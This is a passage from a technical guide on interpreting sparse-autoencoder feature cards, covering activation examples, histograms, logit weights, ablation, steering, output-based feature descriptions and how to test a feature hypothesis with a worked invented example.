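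Many features stop firing when the model reads only a snippet, so the software should compute activations on the full text and then cut out the window to display. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens throughout, so whatever made a feature fire was at most 63 tokens back. Showing all 64 tokens would include every possible cause, but 20 examples would then take up 1,280 tokens.

A card can also show short snippets and help the reader find the rest of the text. In the sae_vis library, when a user hovers over a token, a label shows the number of the text it came from and its position in that text (McDougall, 2024, *SAE Visualizer*).

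### Histograms and density

The activation histogram shows how often a feature fires at each level of activation. Templeton and colleagues leave out the zeros because the bar at zero would dwarf the others. For a feature with a density of 1 in 1,000, it would be 999 times as tall as all the other bars combined.

When zeros are left out, weak firings often make up most of the histogram. Bricken and colleagues therefore also plot a version in which each firing counts in proportion to its activation. In the previous section's example of 1,000 firings, the weak ones make up 80% of the ordinary histogram but only 40% of the weighted one. The ordinary version is better for seeing what the feature usually does, while the weighted version gives a better idea of which firings affect the model's predictions most, since strong activations generally have larger effects.

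A histogram with two humps suggests that a feature may have two uses. Bricken and colleagues found one such feature that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS One* in citation codes, and they describe it as having a single meaning in the larger hump. Snippets from only one part of the range would not show the other hump.

The bars can also show something about the text or the model's output. For the Arabic-script feature, Bricken and colleagues coloured the histogram by whether a separate test identified each token as Arabic script. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* groups texts by a feature's highest activation in each and plots the classifier's average probability for every category. For a feature that fires on descriptions of sports statistics, the probability of "Sports" is high at every activation level. A separate table shows how often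 the classifier was right or wrong on the texts that activated the feature.

Density reduces the histogram to one number. It counts a barely active token the same as a very active one and doesn't show how the firings are spread across documents. A thousand firings in a million tokens could come from every token of two 500-token articles or from one token in each of a thousand articles.

Even so, density can help a reader decide whether a card is worth studying. In one of their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found two main clusters of features, with densities around 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. In their experience, almost all features in the denser cluster were interpretable and almost none in the rarer one. They suspect the rarer cluster is an artifact of SAE training and doesn't reflect anything in the language model.

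A feature's density sometimes also shows how common something is in the text. The "pone" feature fires on 0.02% of tokens, so the researchers concluded that at least 1 in 10,000 tokens in the Pile is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal.

### Tables of active tokens

A token table counts how often a feature fires on each token and lists the tokens with the highest counts. It quickly shows whether the feature fires almost entirely on one word or on many different tokens in one kind of text. It also covers far more firings than a page of snippets.

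But a token table discards the context. Imagine a sample of 10 million tokens in which "the" appears 500,000 times. One feature fires on "the" everywhere, and another fires on it only in mathematical writing:

| Feature | All firings | Firings on "the" | Share of firings on "the" | Share of all "the" tokens that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" anywhere | 500,000 | 490,000 | 98% | 98% |
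| "the" in mathematics | 1,500 | 1,470 | 98% | 0.3% |

The two features look identical if the table gives only the share of firings. The last column shows that the mathematical feature is inactive on nearly every "the", but readers still need snippets to see which ones it fires on.

Features like this are common. In one large SAE, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, so a token table would put "the" at the top of each one's card. Their feature for "the" in mathematics also fires on words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows. These words would look like errors in a token table, but they make sense alongside the list of next tokens the feature promotes.

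Individual entries in a table of a feature's tokens can mislead when the feature depends on the kind of text. In a DNA feature's table, for example, the token "CAT" could be part of a DNA sequence or refer to an animal.

### Related features and correlated neurons

The correlated-neurons panel mainly helps readers check whether a feature simply duplicates a single neuron. For the Arabic-script feature, the closest neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script accounts for only a small part of its activity. Bricken and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by their contribution to the feature's direction. They found correlation more reliable because, in a few earlier cases, it identified a similar neuron that the other method had missed.

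The top neuron on such a list may match the feature only weakly. For a Hebrew feature in the same study, the best correlation was 0.1. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of a random subset of Claude 3 Sonnet features had no neuron in the preceding layers with a correlation above 0.3. For most features, then, the size of the correlation is more informative than which neuron ranks first.

Lists of related features can be based on two different measurements. Templeton and colleagues compare feature directions by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two directions nearly coincide. Near their Golden Gate Bridge feature they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and further away, Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park. Other tools compare when features fire. McDougall's library, for example, has a table of correlations between pairs of features.

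The two measurements can give different results. Two of the base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found have similar directions, but one fires mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. A list based on direction would include both, but a list of features that fire on the same tokens might omit one.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) arranges related features into families. Its panel names a broad "parent" feature and its narrower "children", with a number from 0 to 1 for how often each child occurs with the parent. In an accompanying graph, the size of each circle shows density, and arrows run from general features to specific ones. The arrows make the hierarchy easy to follow, but they represent features firing together, not one feature causing another to fire.

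### The main tools compared

The best-known interfaces have much in common, but differ in the examples they offer and in what a user can do with them:

| Interface | Examples and related evidence | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Nine-token snippets from across the activation range, with effects on the next token and of removing the feature | Search features, or sort them at random, by highest activation or by density |
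| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Snippets from the top 20 inputs, with a larger random sample on each feature's page | Explore features with similar directions |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Activations on the Pile | Jump to a random feature |
| McDougall's sae_vis, 2024 | Strongest sequences, feature correlations, and the effect of removing the feature when a user hovers over a token | Enter a prompt and rank the features active on it |
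| *SAEDashboard* | Activations, next-token effects and correlations | Choose the panels and produce cards in bulk |
| Neuronpedia | Top activations, statistics, next-token lists, correlated neurons and labels | Test a sentence, vote on labels, comment and save features to lists |

Sorting at random or jumping to a random feature lets visitors see typical features as well as the ones the researchers chose to highlight.

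Viewers also vary in what they cover. According to a note on OpenAI's viewer, only 65,536 of the 16 million features in its GPT-4 SAE were available, about 0.4%, and the activations came from the Pile rather than OpenAI's own training data.

The software that produces the cards is still changing. McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis and points users to SAELens, a larger library that uses a modified copy of sae_vis. *SAEDashboard* now supports cross-layer transcoders, a variant of SAEs that works across several layers of a model, but each display covers only one layer.

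### All the features active on one text

A display can also list the features active on one text, rather than gathering texts for one feature as a feature card does. This helps readers understand how the model processed a particular passage. It can also explain gaps in a card, for example by showing the other feature that fires on the Arabic prefixes the Arabic-script feature misses.

A passage can activate too many features to show them all. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of up to 300 features were active on each token, so a 100-token paragraph could produce close to 30,000 token-feature pairs. Any usable display has to filter and rank them.

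*Announcing Neuronpedia* described an early version of such a view, with filters for tokens and layers. Neuronpedia later added a search that lists the top features for each token. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) demonstrates the search on a text about Magna Carta. The first feature listed fired on 14 tokens, and its label, about historical references, fits the text.

That feature came first because the search sorts by number of active tokens by default. This favours broad features over one that fires very strongly on a single name. If users sort by highest activation instead, large activations on the marker at the start of a text can dominate the results. Users can hide the marker, as well as features above a chosen density.

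The density filter can remove the feature someone is looking for. Lin wanted a feature for words beginning with "z". Such a feature should fire more often than one for "zebra" alone, so Lin had to raise the density limit to keep features like it in the results. Lin then tested a candidate on 427 "z" words from a Scrabble list, and it fired on all of them. This is good evidence of sensitivity, but the test didn't cover words beginning with other letters.

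### Cards for auditing a verdict

In October 2026, Dugan and colleagues combined the two kinds of view for people who need to check why a detector classified a text as AI-written. Their intended users include teachers, peer reviewers and compliance officers, who may have to justify the result to the person affected.

The detector runs a text through a language model and SAEs at four of its layers, and takes each feature's highest activation in the document. It multiplies each of these activations by a learned weight and adds up the results, so every feature has its own contribution to the verdict. A positive contribution favours "AI" and a negative one favours "human". The researchers discard features whose labels score too low in an automated test. They also tuned the training so that 30 to 100 features would contribute to the verdict on a typical document, few enough for a person to read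 through.

The user pastes a text into the interface and sees the prediction, with cards for the features that pushed it most strongly in each direction. Each card gives the feature's label, the label's score, the feature's contribution to the prediction, and the number of times the feature appeared in human and AI texts in the training data. The interface highlights the tokens in the pasted text where these features are active. Hovering over a card hides the highlights of all other features, and hovering over a token opens a longer description with common keywords.

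Some of the features from the peer-review detectors show what an auditor might find:

| What the feature responds to | Average contribution | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | +0.672 | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | +0.515 | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | −0.919 | 78,205 | 10,209 |

The contributions are on a logarithmic scale, so +0.672 roughly doubles the odds of an "AI" verdict. A reviewer who formats headings this way could point to the card when contesting the result. Dugan and colleagues think some formatting clues may be legitimate, since they may be consistent habits of AI writing, but want the people running a detector to be able to judge each clue for themselves.

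The detector uses only each feature's highest activation in the document, so a second "potential" with a weaker activation is coloured but doesn't affect the verdict. Marking the peak token would help on this card, although it can mislead on an ordinary one.

Users can also raise the minimum label score, which leaves fewer but better-described features. In one of the peer-review detectors, the average number of features contributing to a document is 79 at a minimum score of 0, 50 at 0.7 and 34 at 0.85. Raising the minimum may also change the verdict, because the detector uses a different set of features.

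To test whether the cards describe the detector accurately, Dugan and colleagues gave Gemini, Google's language model, one feature description at a time and asked it to rewrite documents without that property. They then compared the change in the verdict with the feature's stated contribution. The correlations were 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. In general text, many common features of two of the three detectors respond to punctuation and sentence boundaries, which are hard to remove without changing the meaning.

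The labels can still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the training texts never contain "Tom" anywhere else, the label may mention only the name and still get a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the features they examined had nearly perfect labels, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Highlighting can't reveal that the "Tom" label is too broad when the audited text also contains "Hello Tom", but an auditor can delete "Hello", run the text again and see whether "Tom" is still highlighted.

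## Showing what a feature does to the model's output

The examples and highlighting on a card show when a feature fires, but not whether its firing affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function. This could happen because SAE training rewards only a sparse, accurate reconstruction of the model's activity, so an SAE could learn a feature for a pattern that later layers ignore.

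Evidence about a feature's effect on the output is a useful check because, as Bricken and colleagues note, SAE training never uses that effect. When a feature that fires on DNA sequences also makes DNA letters more likely to come next, training didn't force the two to agree.

### Logit weights

Logit weights estimate how much a feature, per unit of activation, directly raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues calculate them by following the feature's direction through the rest of their one-layer model. In their SAE, feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, its activation times its direction, to the rebuilt outputs of a layer of neurons. From there, the model takes three steps:

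1. It multiplies the neurons' outputs by a matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ and adds the result to a running vector.
2. It normalises that vector by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread.
3. It multiplies the vector by the output matrix $W_{\text{unembed}}$, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Dividing by the spread is the only step that isn't linear, because the spread depends on everything else in the vector. Bricken and colleagues approximate it with a fixed matrix $L$, and write the subtraction of the mean as a matrix $\pi$. The feature then adds $f_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$ to the scores, where

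$$\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbf{d}_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

This vector has one logit weight per token. Many later SAEs rebuild the running vector itself, in which case $W_{\text{down}}$ drops out.

The model converts the scores $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the weights have no natural zero. Bricken and colleagues shift them so that each feature's median weight is zero. A positive weight then means that the feature raises a token's score relative to the median token's.

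Because of the exponential, the size of a weight matters a great deal. If a feature adds $f_i w$ to one token's score and leaves the others alone, it multiplies that token's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{f_i w}$. A weight of 0.4 at an activation of 5 adds 2.0 to the score and multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 7%. A weight of 0.07 at the same activation multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. Doubling the activation squares the factor:

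| Activation | Odds multiplied by, weight 0.4 | Odds multiplied by, weight 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 55 | 2.0 |

Bricken and colleagues list three reasons why logit weights could overstate how much the model uses a feature. The weights may be too small to have a noticeable effect, even when multiplied by the activations. The feature may fire only where other features make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely, and multiplying odds of one in a million by seven changes almost nothing. The approximation of the normalisation step may also be poor. They don't think these problems arise in practice, because removing their Arabic-script feature had the effects they expected from its weights.

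### Why some lists of promoted tokens make no sense

A card lists promoted tokens even when the feature promotes nothing in particular, because some tokens always have the highest weights. One example is Neuronpedia's card for feature 512 in an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Language models wrote the card's two labels, which are about web links and navigation elements on websites. Yet the promoted tokens include "usty", "confronted", "editorial" and "Sawyer", with weights of 0.06 or 0.07. The most suppressed tokens are just as miscellaneous and have weights of about −0.06.

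Chance alone could produce such a list. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if a feature's weights were random draws from a bell curve, the largest would typically be more than four standard deviations above the mean. Bricken and colleagues saw a broad hump of weights around zero for the features they examined closely, and suspect that it comes from interference between features that share the same neurons. Their DNA feature also had a separate group of tokens with much higher weights, with combinations such as "AGT" and "GCC" at the top. A histogram of the weights would help a reader tell a meaningful list from the upper edge of the central hump.

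A feature with small weights can still affect the model's output, because the effect also depends on the feature's activation. A weight of 0.07 would add 2.0 to a score at an activation of about 29. The card for feature 512 shows no examples, so readers can't see how high its activations go.

Logit weights also measure only a feature's direct effect on the output. A feature in layer 15, about halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, can also affect the output by changing what later layers compute. Some entries look like nonsense but are readable text. One promoted token on this card appears as `à¥Ĥà¤ķ`, which is how the tokenizer's byte codes display two characters of Devanagari, a script used for Hindi.

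### Predicting promoted tokens from a label

If a label written from a feature's examples also describes its effect on the output, a reader should be able to predict from the label alone which tokens the feature promotes. Bricken and colleagues tested this with Claude, which had written the labels from examples of where each feature fired. Given a label and a new token, Claude judged whether the feature should make that token more likely. Half of the test tokens were among those the feature promotes most and half were random, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

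Claude judged tokens correctly 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons. It would get the same averages by judging every token correctly for 48% of the features and 16% of the neurons, and guessing for the rest. What triggers a feature thus often indicates what it promotes, at least in a one-layer model, where no later layers come between the feature and the output.

### Removing a feature

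Ablation measures how a feature affects the model's predictions on actual text. Bricken and colleagues run a text through the model up to the SAE's layer, subtract the feature's contribution at every token, and then run the rest of the model. They compare the probability of each token with and without the feature. Their interface underlines a token in blue if the feature made it more likely and in red if the feature made it less likely.

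The model predicts each token from the position before it, so in a one-layer model the activation that explains an underline is one token to its left. For example, removing the DNA feature worsens the prediction of the letters that follow the punctuation in `5'-TCT`. In a deeper model, a feature can also affect tokens much later in the text.

Ablating every active feature separately is slow because each one needs its own run of the model. Templeton and colleagues often used a faster estimate, called attribution, to decide which features to ablate. They choose a next token $t$ and a comparison token $u$, and calculate

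$$a_i = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,(z_t - z_u)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ measures how sensitive the difference between the two scores is to each entry of the activity vector $\mathbf{x}$. A feature has a large attribution if it is active and its direction strongly affects that difference. The same gradient can be used to compute the attribution of every feature, so it only has to be calculated once.

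*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested how well a feature's activation and attribution track the effect of ablating it, using two prompts. In one, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The other asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correlation with ablation effects was about 0.81 for attribution and only 0.12 for activation.

In the basketball prompt, the five features with the largest ablation effects included one for California and one for the Los Angeles Lakers, both intermediate steps toward the answer, Sacramento. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Templeton and colleagues call this prompt "somewhat cherry-picked", and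 two prompts can't establish a typical correlation, but they show that a display sorted by activation can place the features that matter most to an answer far down the list.

Ablating one feature at a time can also miss effects when several features play similar roles. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated control tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the model's answers to placeholder text. A feature whose card has almost no coloured underlines may therefore have substitutes.

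### Steering

In steering, researchers set a feature's activation to a chosen value and see what the model writes. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the activity at a layer into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. They change one feature's activation in the reconstruction, add the unchanged error back, and let the model continue.

When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They had interpreted the feature only from texts that activated it, but raising its activation had the expected effect in a conversation where it would normally be inactive.

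Changing the value of a feature for errors in code had several effects. When researchers set it to a high positive value, Claude invented an error message for code that had no bug. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output of faulty code as if the bug weren't there. When they also added the `>>>` that marks a new line of input, Claude rewrote the code correctly, although this result was sensitive to the exact prompt. Examples of faulty code alone could not have shown that the feature affects how Claude handles bugs.

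Steering usually pushes the model outside its normal range. Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a feature above its observed maximum to get interesting results. They suspect this was because they changed one feature alone, when related features would normally be active with it. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically wrote nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows what steering the feature can make Claude do, but not how much the feature contributes when someone merely mentions the bridge.

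The steering strength needed also varies from feature to feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) partly predicted this strength from how closely other features' directions cluster around a feature's own, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, one of their models, this measure predicted whether a feature would respond to steering, but not how the responsive features ranked.

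Changing the steering strength can change what a feature appears to mean. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered features that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on their strongest examples. Steering also produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. They therefore recommend testing several strengths, both single features and groups, and random directions for comparison. Without random directions, it is hard to tell whether an odd change in style comes from the feature or would follow from any disturbance to the model.

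*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects also vary between inputs and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. A card with one steered text for one prompt doesn't show this variation.

### When triggers and effects differ

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE's encoder as a detector and its decoder as a generator. The two have separate weights, so a feature can promote something different from what triggers it.

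*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but makes the model more likely to output words about war. Together, these inputs and outputs suggest trade wars and bidding wars. To capture such effects, the researchers had a language model write descriptions from either the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights or the tokens whose scores changed most when they steered the feature. They compared these with descriptions based on maximum-activating examples.

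In the output test, a language model read a description and three sets of steered texts, one from the feature in question and two from random features. It had to pick the matching set, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. These are the pass rates for SAEs trained on the running vector:

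| Source of the description | Output test, Gemma 2 2B | Output test, GPT-2 Small | Input test, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 49% | 44% | 44% |
| Logit weights | 57% | 43% | 24% |
| Score changes under steering | 55% | 43% | 25% |

Descriptions based on output were better at identifying the steered texts from Gemma, but not those from GPT-2 Small. They were much worse at predicting what activates GPT-2 features. Descriptions that combined all three sources usually did best on both tests, passing the output test for Gemma about 66% of the time.

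The researchers also compared descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. For 41 features, the top examples and the logit weights led to similar descriptions. For 23, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the logit weights suggested a broader concept. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

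Output-based descriptions don't require a search through a large body of text. For a set of Gemma 2 2B features, using logit weights took about 140 times less computation than searching for top examples. These descriptions can also help find text that activates features thought to be dead. One test used promoted and suppressed tokens to write prompts for 1,850 features without known activations. In SAEs trained on the running vector, 62% of these features fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9% in SAEs trained on individual layers' outputs. Most of the features that fired needed only the start-of-text marker and a single token, so it is unclear how many would ever fire in ordinary writing.

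Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, raise a more basic objection, that labels based on examples assume every feature has a meaning to describe. Some features may instead have a computational role that comes from SAE training. Liu and Deng interpret features from the weights alone and check the results by ablation.

### Choosing features for steering

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separately measured what activates a feature and how it affects the output, for thousands of features in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they steered the feature strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how likely the best-ranked token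 from the list became.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both.

Agreement between a card's examples and its promoted tokens is a poor guide to whether steering will work, as two features show. A layer 8 feature fires on "primary", and the tokens with its highest logit weights are also forms of "primary", so its card looks convincing. But weak and medium steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A layer 22 feature promotes forms of "hair" but has an input score of zero, so its card would look inconsistent. Steering it still produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose "hair was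 a mess".

Arad and colleagues then tested whether output scores could help people choose features to steer. They used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered answers on whether they include the intended concept, read fluently and follow the instructions. The average scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
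| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares their results with the original ones. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose features scored too low. The results still support choosing features by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also supports this, finding that choosing only the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering.

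### Describing both ends of a feature

Some labels combine the two kinds of evidence. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method shows a language model the strongest activating tokens, some surrounding text, and the ten most promoted tokens. For one GPT-2 feature, OpenAI's o3 wrote a label about photo captions because most of the promoted tokens were photography terms. This label would be hard to guess from the snippet listed with it, which is about a man walking out of a branch of something. But readers can't tell from a single label which part describes what activates the feature and which part describes its effect on the output.

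Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that keeps them separate. For each feature, a language model writes one description of what activates it, another of what it promotes, and a third of how the two are connected. The agent then tests each description:

- For the input, it writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. At least 80% of each group must behave as predicted.
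- For the output, it steers the feature in texts that activate it and checks whether the description covers the tokens whose scores rise. Wrongly covering tokens whose scores fall lowers the result.
- For the connection, a language model rates how well the evidence supports it on a scale from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 passes.

If a description fails, the agent can revise it or gather more evidence, for up to ten rounds. In a test on 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, the share that passed all three checks rose from 8% to 80%.

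The agent can also try every token in the vocabulary in a short prompt. Neuronpedia's examples for one feature were mostly the English word "the", but the agent found that the feature also fired on Italian words such as "nella" ("in the") and related forms in other languages. Another feature didn't fire on any token by itself, but fired on words such as "flawless" after "Despite".

Liu and colleagues sorted the 215 features with reliable descriptions of both ends into three groups:

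| Relation | Share | What activates the feature | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift: different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

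The shares depend on where one draws the line between Equivalent and Shift. A feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" counts as a Shift, though it could reasonably count as Equivalent.

The annotation study suggests that this line is hard to draw consistently. Two researchers with experience of SAEs assessed 40 features without seeing the agent's scores or each other's answers. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the explanation of the connection was plausible, but they chose the same relation for only 70%. Cohen's kappa for the relations was 0.576, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding that triggers and effects often differ is more secure than the exact share of Shifts, especially since the manual comparison of 100 Gemma features also found similar descriptions for fewer than half.

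Liu and colleagues also used the agent's descriptions to choose features for steering in 500 AxBench cases, this time at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over different shares of features kept, performance was 23.2% higher with the agent's selection than with no selection, and 30.5% higher than with selection by output score. These figures imply that selecting by output score did about 6% worse than not selecting at all, so the gains that Arad and colleagues found on the larger Gemma model may not carry over to other models. The agent also used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, so describing all 16,384 features in one of these SAEs would take more than 12 billion tokens.

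## Reading a card and testing the interpretation

A person reads a card by looking for one property of the text that would explain every panel. A property that fits is easy to find. Readers in the BERT study saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in the top sentences for neurons. An interpretation is more credible if people use it to make predictions that could turn out wrong. The steps below combine practices from several research groups.

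### Forming a hypothesis

It is best to cover the label and read the examples first, which takes no extra effort. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three interpretability researchers examples from four levels of activation for features of Gemma 2 9B, along with phrases on which several machine-written labels agreed. One researcher read the phrases first. For a feature with the phrase "missing", this researcher searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and judged the labels inadequate. The researcher later looked more closely, found the idea in wordings such as "citation omitted", and reversed the judgement. The same thing happened with two more features. The two researchers who began with the examples had no such reversals. Three people are too few to show how common the effect is.

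Labels are more useful when read after the examples. Another researcher saw no pattern in one feature's examples and borrowed the phrase "careful examination of records" from its labels. On rereading the examples, the researcher found several that didn't fit the phrase and marked the labels as needing revision.

Suppose an invented card, with its label covered, shows these snippets. The active token is in bold:

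| Activation | Snippets |
|---|---|
| About 40 | "Preheat the oven to **350**"; "then bake at **375** for 25 minutes" |
| About 25 | "roast the squash at **400**"; "keep the smoker at **225**" |
| About 4 | "a fever of **102**"; "we waited **40** minutes" |

The top row alone suggests only oven temperatures. The second row includes a smoker, which broadens the interpretation to cooking temperatures, and the bottom row includes a body temperature and a length of time.

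The next step is to write down the hypothesis as narrowly as the examples allow. "Cooking" fits most of the snippets but doesn't predict which word in a recipe will activate the feature. "A number that gives a cooking temperature" predicts the word, so a single recipe can count against it. *SAGE* also instructs its language model to be specific, with the example that "English -tion suffixes" is better than "English words".

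A narrow hypothesis should also cover spelling. One researcher in the study by Kim and colleagues remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. For example, the Neuronpedia label for one feature of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B described land-based contexts such as habitats, animals and planets, but tests in *SAGE* showed that the feature responds to the word "terrestrial" itself and to fragments of it.

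### Listing rivals and checking them against the card

A reader with only one hypothesis tends to look for evidence that fits it. *SAGE* therefore asks its language model for four hypotheses after showing it a feature's ten strongest examples, and at least one of them must predict where the feature will stay silent. For the invented card, the rivals might be:

- any number in a recipe
- a cooking temperature
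- any temperature
- any number after "to" or "at"

The tokens without colour on the card may already provide some evidence against a rival hypothesis. In "then bake at 375 for 25 minutes", the feature fires on 375 but not on 25, which counts against "any number in a recipe". The faint colour on "we waited 40 minutes" counts against both temperature hypotheses, but it is weak evidence because the activation is only a tenth of the maximum. It is better to note it as an exception than to broaden the hypothesis to cover waiting times.

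The promoted tokens come next, and they are more useful if the reader first writes down which tokens to expect. Suppose the card lists " degrees", "°" and " Fahrenheit" with logit weights from 1.1 to 1.4, followed by " Hartley" and "ographer" at 0.3. The first three fit a cooking temperature and a fever equally well, so they don't help to choose between those two hypotheses. They do count against the hypothesis "any number after 'to' or 'at'", though not conclusively, since many features promote something different from what activates them.

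Sometimes more than one hypothesis survives because the feature is polysemantic. *SAGE* describes a feature in Qwen3-4B that fires on "amnesty" and also on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The last three share the letters "mst", but those letters alone can't explain the activations, because "Amsterdam" and "hamster" also contain them and don't activate the feature.

### Writing tests that separate the rivals

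A useful test is a text for which the rivals make different predictions. For the invented card, five short texts are enough:

| Text, up to the number | Number in a recipe | Cooking temperature | Any temperature | After "to" or "at" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Preheat the oven to 350" | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| "For the bread dough, weigh out 350" | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| "The surface of Mercury gets hotter than 350" | silent | silent | fires | silent |
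| "Before the loaf goes in, the oven should read 350" | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| "Their office has moved to 350" | silent | silent | silent | fires |

Each column has a different pattern, so the results can match at most one of the four interpretations. All the texts use the same number, so a special response to 350 can't explain any difference between them. The words that set the context come before the number because the model processes text from left to right. In "Add 350 grams of flour", the model has processed only "Add" before it reaches the number, so a lack of activation there wouldn't show whether the feature responds to quantities in recipes. All four interpretations predict activation in the top row, so if the feature doesn't activate there, something is wrong with the test.

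A reader should also decide in advance how strong an activation must be to count as firing. When evaluating a description, *SAGE* counts a sentence as a success only if its highest activation is more than half the maximum in the original ten examples. On the invented card, that cut-off would be about 20, which excludes the fever example.

Tests like these often narrow a label. Neuronpedia's label for another Qwen3-4B feature was about English negative contractions with "n't". The feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the final description in *SAGE* covers only "can't". In Gemma 2 2B, a feature with a label about synchronising threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) activated on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but stayed at its baseline on "He turned the lock on the door."

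To see whether testing produces better descriptions, *SAGE* had a language model write new sentences from each description and measured how often they passed the half-maximum cut-off. Its descriptions beat Neuronpedia's in all 12 layers it examined across three models, though it tested only ten features per layer. In layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, 80% of the sentences written from *SAGE*'s descriptions passed, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. GPT-5 wrote both sets of descriptions from the same kind of examples. But the measure closely resembles the tests that *SAGE* uses to revise its descriptions, so some advantage was likely. When a language model used the descriptions to predict activations on existing text in that layer, the correlation was only slightly higher for *SAGE*, at 0.70 compared with 0.65 for Neuronpedia.

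### The 2023 scoring rubric

Bricken and colleagues had a blinded annotator from their own team read feature cards and score the interpretations. The annotator formed each interpretation from the promoted tokens and from examples across the activation range, then rated it on five items. The annotator scored each activation interval separately against the same overall interpretation.

The table applies the rubric to the invented card and the hypothesis "a number that gives a cooking temperature":

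| Item | Range | Strongest interval | Weakest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Consistency of the most active tokens with it | 0–5 | 5 | 1 |
| Consistency of the promoted tokens with it | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between promoted tokens that fit and those that don't | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 13 | 9 |

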